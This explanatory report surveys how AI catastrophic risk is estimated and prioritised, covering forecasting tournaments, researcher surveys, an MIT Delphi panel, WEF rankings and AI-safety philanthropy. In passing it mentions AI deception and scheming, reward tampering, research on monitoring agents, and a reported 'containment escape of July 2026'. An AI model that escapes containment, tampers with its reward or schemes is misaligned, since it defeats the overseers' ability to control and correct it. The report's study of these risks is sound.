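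In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest a less flattering explanation for the original tournament, which is that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they won't soon be embarrassed by being proved wrong. Participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. They also overestimated how worried other people were about the long run. This pattern fits the explanation, but it would also appear if those participants were right that AI is safe now and dangerous later.

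The disagreement may matter less for setting priorities than one would expect from the numbers. One sceptic said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought the policy should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%.

### What happened when the short-range questions resolved

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* forecasting tournament compares the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

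| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the Olympiad standard in July 2025. The experts' median forecast had been 2030 and the superforecasters' 2035.

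Over all the resolved questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups easily beat members of the public, but the typical individual did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts more so. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million; the actual figure was 0.01 million.

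The institute compared each participant's accuracy on short-range questions with their estimates of long-range risk, including extinction, and found correlations close to zero. A funder therefore cannot use the results so far to decide whether to trust the 0.38% estimate or the 3% estimate more.

Superforecasters' misses on AI progress give them a reason to raise their estimate of extinction risk. Those who answered a follow-up survey had given AI extinction by 2100 a median probability of 0.225% in the tournament. In the survey they gave 1%, on the assumption that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. The survey defined this as AI that can cheaply replace human labour, or that changes the economy as profoundly. Faster progress makes its arrival by 2070 more likely. But the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6% on the same assumption, so a large gap would remain even if both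 groups agreed about the pace of AI progress.

In June 2026 the institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. That spring it had asked a panel when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens within the century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, so the superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than the experts. Both dates deserve caution because forecasters have underestimated AI before, and because the panel answered months before Hubinger reported that AI was speeding up its own development faster than Anthropic had expected.

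AI systems can now produce such forecasts. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), reports a statistical tie, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question. The gap was about 20 points in spring 2025. AI could make it much cheaper to estimate many risks at once and update the estimates every week. But its record comes from questions that resolve within months, so it is no better evidence of skill at forecasting extinction than the superforecasters' record.

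### Surveys of AI researchers

The tournament included about 30 AI experts. In 2023, the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. That outcome is broader than the tournament's definition of extinction, so the 5% does not contradict the AI experts' 3%.

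Other respondents estimated the chance of the same outcome arising because humans could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could lead to extinction, so this narrower question should have produced the lower number. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

Only about 3% of AI researchers named extinction as their greatest worry in a survey led by University College London (UCL), which *Nature* cited in April 2026. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction can still worry more about false information, which is already spreading. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread. A politician could accurately quote the AI Impacts survey to put extinction near the top of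 the agenda, or the UCL survey to put it near the bottom.

The answer format can matter even more than the wording. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed members of the public, and those who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave extinction estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An institute staff member, replying to readers of the Forecasting Research Institute announcement, thought the format would affect experts and superforecasters less, because they were used to probabilities or had already formed a view. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect could exceed the eightfold gap between the two groups on AI.

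Self-selection probably raised the experts' estimates. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in human extinction. The AI Impacts survey drew on a broader population, but only about 15% of the researchers it invited took part.

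### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on these numbers at all. They argued that there are no past AI extinctions from which to calculate a rate, as insurers do with accidents, and no theory of AI comparable to the physics astronomers use to predict an asteroid's path. That leaves personal judgement, which deserves trust when the person has a good record on similar questions, and nobody can build up such a record on an event that happens at most once.

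The tournament's results support much of this. Forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions did not show whose extinction estimates were right, and the estimates did not converge after months of discussion. Karger himself told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers do not yet know how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events.

Karger defended the exercise by arguing that policymakers already rely on unstated forecasts. A legislator who holds a hearing on AI extinction assumes that the risk is large enough to matter. With published figures, everyone has a starting point and critics can say which assumption is wrong. The same reasoning applies to a government that declines to give a number, because it still has to pass a budget. If it spends nothing on preventing AI extinction, it has in practice ranked that risk below everything it funds.

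Narayanan and Kapoor recommend choosing policies that would be worthwhile over a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones. This works well for cheap measures with several benefits, such as better defences against cyberattack. It also fits the tournament's spending results, in which people who gave very different probabilities chose similar uses for a small extra sum. It is less helpful for measures that require large sacrifices and whose value depends on the risk being high. The bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar to ban superintelligence would mean giving up large possible benefits, and whether that is worthwhile could depend on whether the chance of extinction is nearer 0.4%, 3% or Hubinger's 10%.

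## The 2026 expert panel that ranked 24 AI risks

In the tournaments, forecasters judged AI as a single danger alongside nuclear weapons and pathogens. Companies and regulators also have to set priorities among the dangers of AI itself, which range from biased decisions to cyberattacks and systems that pursue goals of their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) ranks 24 of these dangers using the judgements of 272 experts from 37 countries. The lead researchers work at MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and at the University of Queensland in Australia.

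### How the panel worked

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see the group's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a well-known expert to sway the others, and repetition lets people correct misunderstandings. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts finished all of them. In later rounds they saw unsigned comments, AI-written summaries of those comments and charts of everyone's ratings. Their own earlier answers were already on the form, which saved time but made it easy to leave an answer unchanged.

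To qualify, an expert needed two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. The researchers found people through direct invitations, nominations by colleagues, professional networks and a public form where anyone could volunteer. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through a colleague, 163 completed the survey. About 79% of the panel came from North America or Europe. Only 12 members worked for a government and nine for a leading AI company.

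Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. Saeri and colleagues say that the bank did not influence the collection, analysis or reporting of the data. Two of the bank's employees are among the paper's 188 authors, many of whom also sat on the panel.

The list of risks came from the AI Risk Repository, an MIT database that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 categories. Experts rated only the categories they said they knew, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by September 2030. The scale covered ten areas of harm, including these three:

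| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | None, but serious injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
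| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million, or an existential threat to humanity | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

Experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The researchers did not specify which efforts, so two experts could have had quite different policies in mind.

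### The highest-ranked risks

The first five risks in this table had the highest mean severity under business as usual. The sixth is misalignment, which means AI acting against people's goals or values, especially those of its designers and users.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
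| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Misalignment | Below the top five | About 17% | 9% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers systems with abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" is a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. "False information" covers only errors that AI spreads unintentionally, because deliberate disinformation has its own category.

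On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

The order of the top five means little, since only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. The chances of catastrophe are also uncertain, and the 95% confidence intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and power centralisation (12.1% to 24.8%) overlap heavily.

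The panel also rated who is most vulnerable to each risk and who is most responsible for dealing with it. It rated AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. Saeri and colleagues note that a developer who slows down for safety bears the burden while everyone else shares the benefit. The people with the most to lose from a bad ranking of risks therefore have little control over what developers do about those risks.

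### How the measure changes the order

Misalignment has a higher chance of catastrophe than false information, but only false information is in the top five by mean severity. This is because the mean treats the five severity levels as equally spaced, although the financial thresholds mostly rise a hundredfold from one level to the next.

The chance of catastrophe is usually a better guide to expected harm than mean severity is, and ranking by it would put misalignment well above false information. Suppose one risk is equally likely to cause substantial or severe harm and never causes a catastrophe, so its mean severity is 3.5. Another has a 20% chance of causing catastrophic harm, 20% severe, 30% substantial and 30% minor, so its mean is 3.3. The first ranks higher by mean severity, but its expected financial loss is at most about $5 billion, while the second's is at least $20 billion.

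Mitigation changes the order again. Competitive dynamics drops to 7%, below environmental harm, which ties for first at 12%. Someone who expects governments to act would therefore rank these two risks differently from someone who doesn't. The risks that fell most may be easier to reduce, or they may have fallen more because they started higher. Saeri and colleagues say their study design cannot separate these explanations.

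Environmental harm may have ranked high partly because the question was ambiguous. One panellist called the environmental risk severe even without AI, and said AI adds to it. Another, commenting on a different category, asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm AI adds. Anyone who counted existing climate damage would have scored this risk much higher. With only 34 raters, a few such answers could move the average.

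All 272 experts could also choose up to three risks that concerned them most, whether or not they had rated them. The five most common choices were:

- weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%)
- power centralisation (23.5%)
- disinformation and influence (22.1%)
- loss of consensus reality, in which people no longer agree on basic facts (21.6%)
- dangerous capabilities (21.6%)

Competitive dynamics and false information dropped out of the top five. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth here but 20th by severity. The experts also agreed little. Someone choosing three of the 24 risks at random would pick any given one 12.5% of the time, and even the most popular risk was chosen only about twice that often.

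Neither list is clearly better. People who know each risk rated its severity, but, as in the tournaments, specialists may exaggerate the risks they study, and different people rated different risks. For the list of concerns, everyone answered the same question, but this meant that a specialist in algorithmic bias could vote on bioweapons.

### What counts as a catastrophe

A $100 billion loss, a million deaths, permanent worldwide dictatorship and human extinction all score 5, the top level of the scale. Treating the first two as equal implies a value of $100,000 per life. Saeri and colleagues accept that the examples may not be equally severe, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

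The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is therefore compatible with almost any view about extinction. Nearly all of it could come from expensive cyberattacks, or a large part could come from loss of control. The study cannot show whether extinction ranks above or below lesser catastrophes, or which of the 24 risks is most likely to cause extinction.

The threshold for catastrophe also affects how alarming the results look. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after six experts tested the survey, because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion belongs to no level. In the forecasting tournaments, a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people, and estimates of the chance that AI would cause one by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The panel's figure for dangerous capabilities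 is about 60 times the top of that range. Much of the difference probably comes from the definition of catastrophe, but the choice of experts may have widened it. Saeri and colleagues say the panel's judgements agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a loose test by which 3% agrees with 20%.

They also warn that the percentages summarise beliefs, not frequencies, and that 10% is only a reference level, which some risks could cross if the scale changed slightly. A reader could easily miss this in MIT's web summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, whose first takeaway is that 18 risk areas "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe.

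The panel did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe across the 18 risks, and the separate figures do not show that one is nearly certain. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the combined chance would be about 85%. If they all depended on the same events, it could be little more than 20%. Saeri and colleagues think the outcomes are probably correlated.

They argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable under many risk-management frameworks, citing US guidelines on dam safety. But engineers can check estimates of dam risk against past failures, and there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

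The experts also disagreed sharply about the worst outcomes, which the averages don't show, and the researchers didn't define what would count as consensus on severity. On misalignment, one expert expected that by 2030 AI systems would reliably complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, enough for a misaligned system to sustain an attack on critical infrastructure. Another doubted that any AI tool could yet form its own goals. The panel finished eight months before the containment escape of July 2026, so its views on misalignment may be out of date.

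### How categories change the order

The categories overlap, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Loss of control has no category of its own, so an expert who feared it might have put it under misalignment, dangerous capabilities or both.

Some of the risks cause others, and the experts' scores differ partly because they counted these indirect harms differently. One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads directly to racing and unsafe releases. Another gave lack of transparency a low score because its harms would show up under other risks.

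Splitting a danger into several categories can also lower its ranking. False information, disinformation and loss of consensus reality are separate entries; 22.1% of experts chose disinformation and 21.6% chose loss of consensus reality. If few experts chose both, a category combining the two would have ranked first, above weapons and cyberattacks.

The scale made it hard for AI welfare, which concerns possible harm to AI systems themselves, to rank high, because all ten areas of harm were about people, institutions, property or the environment. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts and cautioned that its low ratings do not mean the experts considered it unimportant.

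### Ranking research by what money could achieve

Saeri and colleagues did not ask which risks would be easiest to reduce, so a funder cannot tell from their ranking where to spend. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues came closer to that question in *Expert Survey* (2025). Working with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, they asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. Of the 515 researchers they invited, 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025.

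Respondents used a five-point scale to say how far they agreed with two statements about an area. The first was that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues called the two averages importance and tractability and multiplied them to get a "promise" score out of 25:

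| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing for CBRN weapons abilities | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Testing for cyberattack abilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |

Tractability has a large effect on the promise scores. Access control, which limits who can reach a model and how, scored 4.75 for importance, as high as testing for deception, but only 2.75 for tractability, so its promise score was about 13. O'Brien and colleagues think such security work needs larger and longer programmes. A funder with $500 million and ten years could reasonably choose it over several areas in the table.

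Small changes in the ratings could alter the exact order. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and if one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, the area would have dropped to third. The researchers excluded 29 areas because too few people had rated them, and they describe the results as directional.

Respondents may also have favoured their own work. The researchers mainly invited people who had written important papers in each area, then encouraged them to rate the areas they knew best. All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area as both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues read this as broad optimism about useful research, but it could also show that respondents think their own field deserves more money.

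Like the Delphi study, this survey makes it hard to distinguish extinction from smaller catastrophes, because any area that might prevent 100 deaths could get full marks for importance. This survey places 100 deaths beside $10 billion, which implies $100 million per life, a thousand times the Delphi study's rate. Economic damage therefore counts for much more, relative to deaths, in the Delphi study. Both sets of researchers wanted thresholds that experts could easily apply, and neither claimed to be setting a price on life.

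### AI among 33 global risks

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) compares AI with dangers of every kind. The Forum, best known for its annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, surveyed 1,302 people in August and September 2025. About 38% came from business, 24% from academia, 13% from civil society and 10% from government. They rated the likely impact of 33 risks from 1 to 7 over the next two years and the next ten, and the Forum ranked the risks by average score:

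| Risk | Rank over 2 years | Rank over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 30 | 5 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | 4 |
| Cyber insecurity | 6 | 8 |
| Infectious diseases | 27 | 22 |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 28 | 20 |

AI rose further than any other risk between the two-year and ten-year lists, and its average score went from 3.50 to 5.28. It moved from below infectious diseases and weapons of mass destruction to above both.

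Each respondent also chose the one risk they thought most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. AI came eighth, although it was 30th for severity over two years. Votes were spread over so many risks that 4% of respondents was enough to put AI in eighth place. The severity ranking averages everyone's scores, so a small group that is very worried about AI affects it much less.

The Forum defines the AI risk as almost any negative consequence of advances in AI, but lists false information, cyber insecurity, unemployment and armed conflict separately. It suggests that respondents ranked AI low over the next two years because they saw its effects as distant or as part of other risks. If they saw them as part of other risks, moving AI-generated falsehoods and cyberattacks into the AI category could raise its two-year rank without anyone becoming more worried.

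The Forum also asked more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies to name the biggest threats to their own countries over the next two years. AI ranked first in three countries and in the top five in 20.

None of these rankings shows how seriously respondents take extinction. The report calls loss of control to AI systems "the ultimate threat to societies", but its chapter on AI deals mainly with jobs, loss of purpose and military use. A respondent who gave AI a 7 may have been thinking of mass unemployment or of human extinction.

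## Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

A philanthropist who spends more on AI has less left for pandemics or malaria, whereas people who answered the World Economic Forum's survey could give AI the top score without lowering their other scores. The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It also funds other causes, including global health and farm animal welfare. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that the organization was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026.

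### How AI moved up the list

Coefficient Giving began as a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell. *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (Berger, 2014), an early comparison of risks, put biosecurity first, geoengineering (artificially cooling the planet) second and AI third. Alexander Berger, now Coefficient Giving's chief executive, defined global catastrophic risks as dangers that could change humanity's very long-term path for the worse, which includes a dramatic slowdown in the rise of living standards as well as extinction.

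Berger judged risks by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. Natural risks scored poorly on importance. If humanity had faced a 10% chance of extinction every 10,000 years, its chance of lasting 300,000 years would have been only about 4%, so the natural risk is probably much lower. Humanity has no such record of surviving new technologies. Nuclear war was dangerous enough to qualify, but other philanthropists already spent tens of millions of dollars on it, and hundreds of millions a year on climate change.

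AI came third because most academic AI researchers seemed unworried about powerful autonomous systems, and Berger was inclined to defer to them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, dissented, arguing that the stakes justified work on AI even if it was unlikely to achieve anything.

In March 2015 Open Philanthropy (2015) kept biosecurity as its top priority and placed AI in a second group with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. The staff thought AI might be an even greater threat than biological risks, but they ranked biosecurity first partly because it suited a full-time specialist, who could look for ways to influence much larger government budgets. Few people worked on AI risk, and Elon Musk had just promised $10 million for it, so the staff did not know what would be left to fund.

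By then Berger's reason for caution had weakened. An open letter that followed the Future of Life Institute's conference on AI risk had persuaded the staff that a wide range of experts considered the risks real. In August, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) listed only a few organisations in the field, and the best established had budgets of about $1 million a year each. The staff classed this study as a "shallow investigation", a brief look that helps them decide what to research next. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that they had also given the institute $1,186,000 to support more of the research proposals it had received. Work on that grant convinced them that AI might deserve a full-time employee too, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*.

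AI became a major priority in 2016. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance that within 20 years there would be "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He considered the cause exceptionally important and highly neglected. His main doubt had long been whether progress was possible, but conversations with researchers had convinced him that they could already work on useful technical problems, such as stopping an AI system from tampering with its reward signal.

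Karnofsky put no numbers on the three tests, but wrote that the stakes more than made up for the low probability. According to Coefficient Giving's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the staff judged importance by asking what the most extreme scenarios were, even if unlikely. That question favours AI over causes with a large but limited benefit, such as a change in US housing policy.

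He also worried about an echo chamber, because his closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community both reinforced his view. His team asked 35 AI researchers for a conversation and spoke to 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, but a few prominent researchers they thought likely to be sceptical declined to talk. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* describes changes of view over the same few years about AI risk, the people and ideas of effective altruism, and how much weight to give metrics and feedback loops. These changes may all have been improvements, but they make it hard to tell how much was due to new evidence and how much to the influence of new associates.

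The early bet on fast progress now looks good. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger admitted that colleagues who expected rapid advances had made more accurate predictions than he had. But their success with near-term forecasts is weak evidence that they are right about extinction, as the forecasting tournament showed.

### How much goes to AI

Coefficient Giving divides its money among four "worldviews", or sets of moral and practical assumptions, instead of comparing all its causes on a single measure of good. The four are global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and a view that includes animals. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* explains that campaigns against factory farming could be far better value than global health programmes if chickens matter even a little, but are worthless if chickens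 do not matter at all. More data would not settle whether chickens matter. Separate budgets also prevent one huge estimate from determining all the spending. If every cause were compared in a single calculation, anyone who accepted Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives would spend the whole budget on preventing extinction.

The method does not determine the size of each budget. Open Philanthropy said in 2016 that diversifying did not mean dividing money evenly, and Coefficient Giving still says it has no precise formula. In early 2018, Open Philanthropy tentatively planned to give at least half of its capital to work judged by its effect on the long-term future and about 10% to straightforward charity. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, would make the final decision.

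Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives recent amounts for two causes:

| Cause | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |
| AI dollars per biosecurity dollar | 5.6 | 5.4 | Not yet comparable |

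Coefficient Giving devoted about a third of its spending to AI in 2025 and about half in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million to AI, slightly more than in all of 2025. One grant of $160 million, to a new alignment research organisation, Resolution, was about as large as all of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants that year up to then.

### Whether a calculation supports the split

A ratio of 5.5 to 1 does not follow from anything Coefficient Giving has published about its method. Worldview diversification cannot explain it, because AI and biosecurity both seem to belong to the worldview concerned with global catastrophic risk.

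The organisation does have a principle for dividing money between causes within a worldview. Berger's letter describes trying to equalise marginal returns, which means moving money towards causes where an extra dollar would do more good, until it would do equal good in all of them. Checking whether the split meets that standard would require an estimate of what another million dollars would achieve in each field.

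A rough version of such an estimate assumes that each doubling of a funder's spending removes the same share of either risk. The funder then does the most good by dividing money in proportion to the size of the risks. Ord's figures, 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, imply a split of 3 to 1. The extinction forecasts of the tournament's domain experts also imply 3 to 1, but those of the superforecasters imply 38 to 1. Coefficient Giving's ratio falls inside that range, as would almost any ratio that clearly favoured AI. The calculation also leaves out what others spend. The US government alone spent about $5 billion on biosecurity in 2012, by Berger's figures, which could justify giving AI a larger share.

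Work on AI risk is much less neglected than it was in 2015, and neglectedness was a large part of the original case for funding it. In 2015, an extra million dollars would have added at least 8% to the combined total of Musk's donation and the budgets of the two best-known research groups. An extra million now adds less than 0.1% to what Coefficient Giving alone expects to spend on AI in a year. By the formula that 80,000 Hours uses, the next dollar achieves as much as it did in 2015 only if the product of importance and tractability has risen about eightyfold. Both may have risen a good deal. Berger wrote that more capable AI systems had made practical safety experiments easier, and AI that could transform society now seems much closer.

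The number of staff also affects how much each cause receives. Berger warned in March 2026 that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. In the spring, Coefficient Giving (2026) advertised for grantmakers and expected to give about $1 billion to AI and biosecurity together. By the end of the summer, it expected to give more than that to AI alone. In the job advertisement, it described a shortage of people, not funding, as the biggest bottleneck. Each grantmaker handles an average of at least $10 million a year. Hiring five people for AI and one for biosecurity could therefore set the ratio of funding between them before anyone compared the two risks.

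Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, complains that donors and researchers generally put little effort into choosing among projects across different causes. It has an interest in making this complaint, because it was launching a fund to choose among such projects, but Coefficient Giving's split between AI and biosecurity is consistent with the complaint.

### Who approves a grant

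Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes five stages. A grant investigator finds a possible recipient, studies the proposal, and writes up the case for funding it. A manager and senior leaders then decide whether to recommend the grant. Finally, an outside partner or Coefficient Giving's own grantmaking entity makes the legally binding decision and pays the grant. More than 99.5% of the grants that passed internal review have received funding, so the decision is effectively made before this last step.

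By 2026 Coefficient Giving had shortened its internal review, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The approval came 12 days after its first conversation about the idea. Faster decisions make sense if dangerous AI is only a few years away, but they also mean two people can decide which research a field pursues.

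Larger decisions about how to divide money between causes are made at a higher level. GiveWell (2025) reported that Coefficient Giving's board had approved its allocation to GiveWell's recommended charities for 2026. Tuna, who chairs the organisation, described her part in choosing AI in the Stanford PACS interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. She cared most about global health, and for years she did not fully share her colleagues' urgency about AI. She changed her mind as AI advanced and because she trusted the people closest to the subject. Deferring to specialists gave Coefficient Giving an early start on AI, but specialists may overrate the risks they study.

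### How the S-process combines several judgements

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is much smaller than Coefficient Giving and chooses its grants differently. It had arranged about $152 million in grants since 2019, including $35 million in 2025, according to figures from its homepage copied by the reference site Longterm Wiki. Coefficient Giving committed more than twice that total to AI in August 2026.

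The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls its method the S-process, where S stands for simulation. In each round, the funders agree on four to twelve recommenders, who read the applications and meet several times, according to the fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists Scott Alexander among the 2024 recommenders, and that round had separate "fairness" and "freedom" tracks with their own recommenders.

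By one participant's account, the algorithm works like this:

1. For each applicant, a recommender states how valuable the first dollar would be and at what total another dollar would be worth nothing. The value falls in a straight line between those points unless the recommender bends it.
2. The recommenders read one another's notes, discuss them and adjust their figures.
3. Each funder sets a similar line for each recommender, to show how much money the funder wants that person to direct. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement* also describes this step.
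4. The program gives the next $1,000 to the recommender whom the funder currently values most. It passes the money to the applicant that this recommender values most.
5. The program lowers both values and repeats the step until the money runs out or nobody values another dollar.

With straight lines, the value of the next dollar to an applicant is

*a*(1 − *x* ÷ *c*)

where *a* is the value of the first dollar, *x* is what the applicant has already received through any recommender, and *c* is the total at which the value reaches zero.

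In an invented round, a funder has $600,000 and trusts two recommenders, Ana and Ben, equally. Three groups apply. Each cell below gives the value of the first dollar and the point at which the value reaches zero:

| Recommender | AI alignment group | Pandemic group | Nuclear group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10, zero at $500,000 | 7, zero at $350,000 | 0 |
| Ben | 4, zero at $400,000 | 5, zero at $500,000 | 9, zero at $300,000 |

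Steps of $100,000 keep the example short. Because the funder trusts them equally, Ana and Ben take turns:

| Turn | Alignment | Pandemic | Nuclear | Money goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 7 | 0 | Alignment |
| Ben | 3 | 5 | 9 | Nuclear |
| Ana | 8 | 7 | 0 | Alignment |
| Ben | 2 | 5 | 6 | Nuclear |
| Ana | 6 | 7 | 0 | Pandemic |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 3 | Pandemic |

Each group receives $200,000, even though Ana thinks the nuclear group deserves nothing. A committee that averaged the two sets of scores would have given $300,000 to alignment, $200,000 to the pandemic group and $100,000 to the nuclear group. The Survival and Flourishing Fund intends this difference. Its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* says the process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone likes.

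Exaggeration also achieves less than it would in a committee. If Ana multiplied all her scores by ten, averaging would give the nuclear group nothing, but the S-process would produce the same result as before, because it compares her scores only with one another.

Ana could still gain from a subtler kind of dishonesty. If she pretended to care little about pandemics, her last $100,000 would go to alignment and Ben would give his to the pandemic group. Her true scores for each $100,000 would then add up to 31 points, compared with 30 if she is honest. The recommenders' discussions may discourage this, since she would have to defend a low score for a group she likes.

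The algorithm combines the judgements of several recommenders, but the funder helps choose them, decides how far to trust each one and can reject the result. If the funder in the example trusted only Ana, alignment would receive $400,000 and the nuclear group nothing. The S-process also compares applicants rather than risks, so if no promising nuclear group applies, work on preventing nuclear war gets no money, however dangerous the recommenders think nuclear war is.

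### How concentrated the money is

An August 2026 digest of AI safety funders gives these estimates:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
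| All others | About $30 million | About $50 million |

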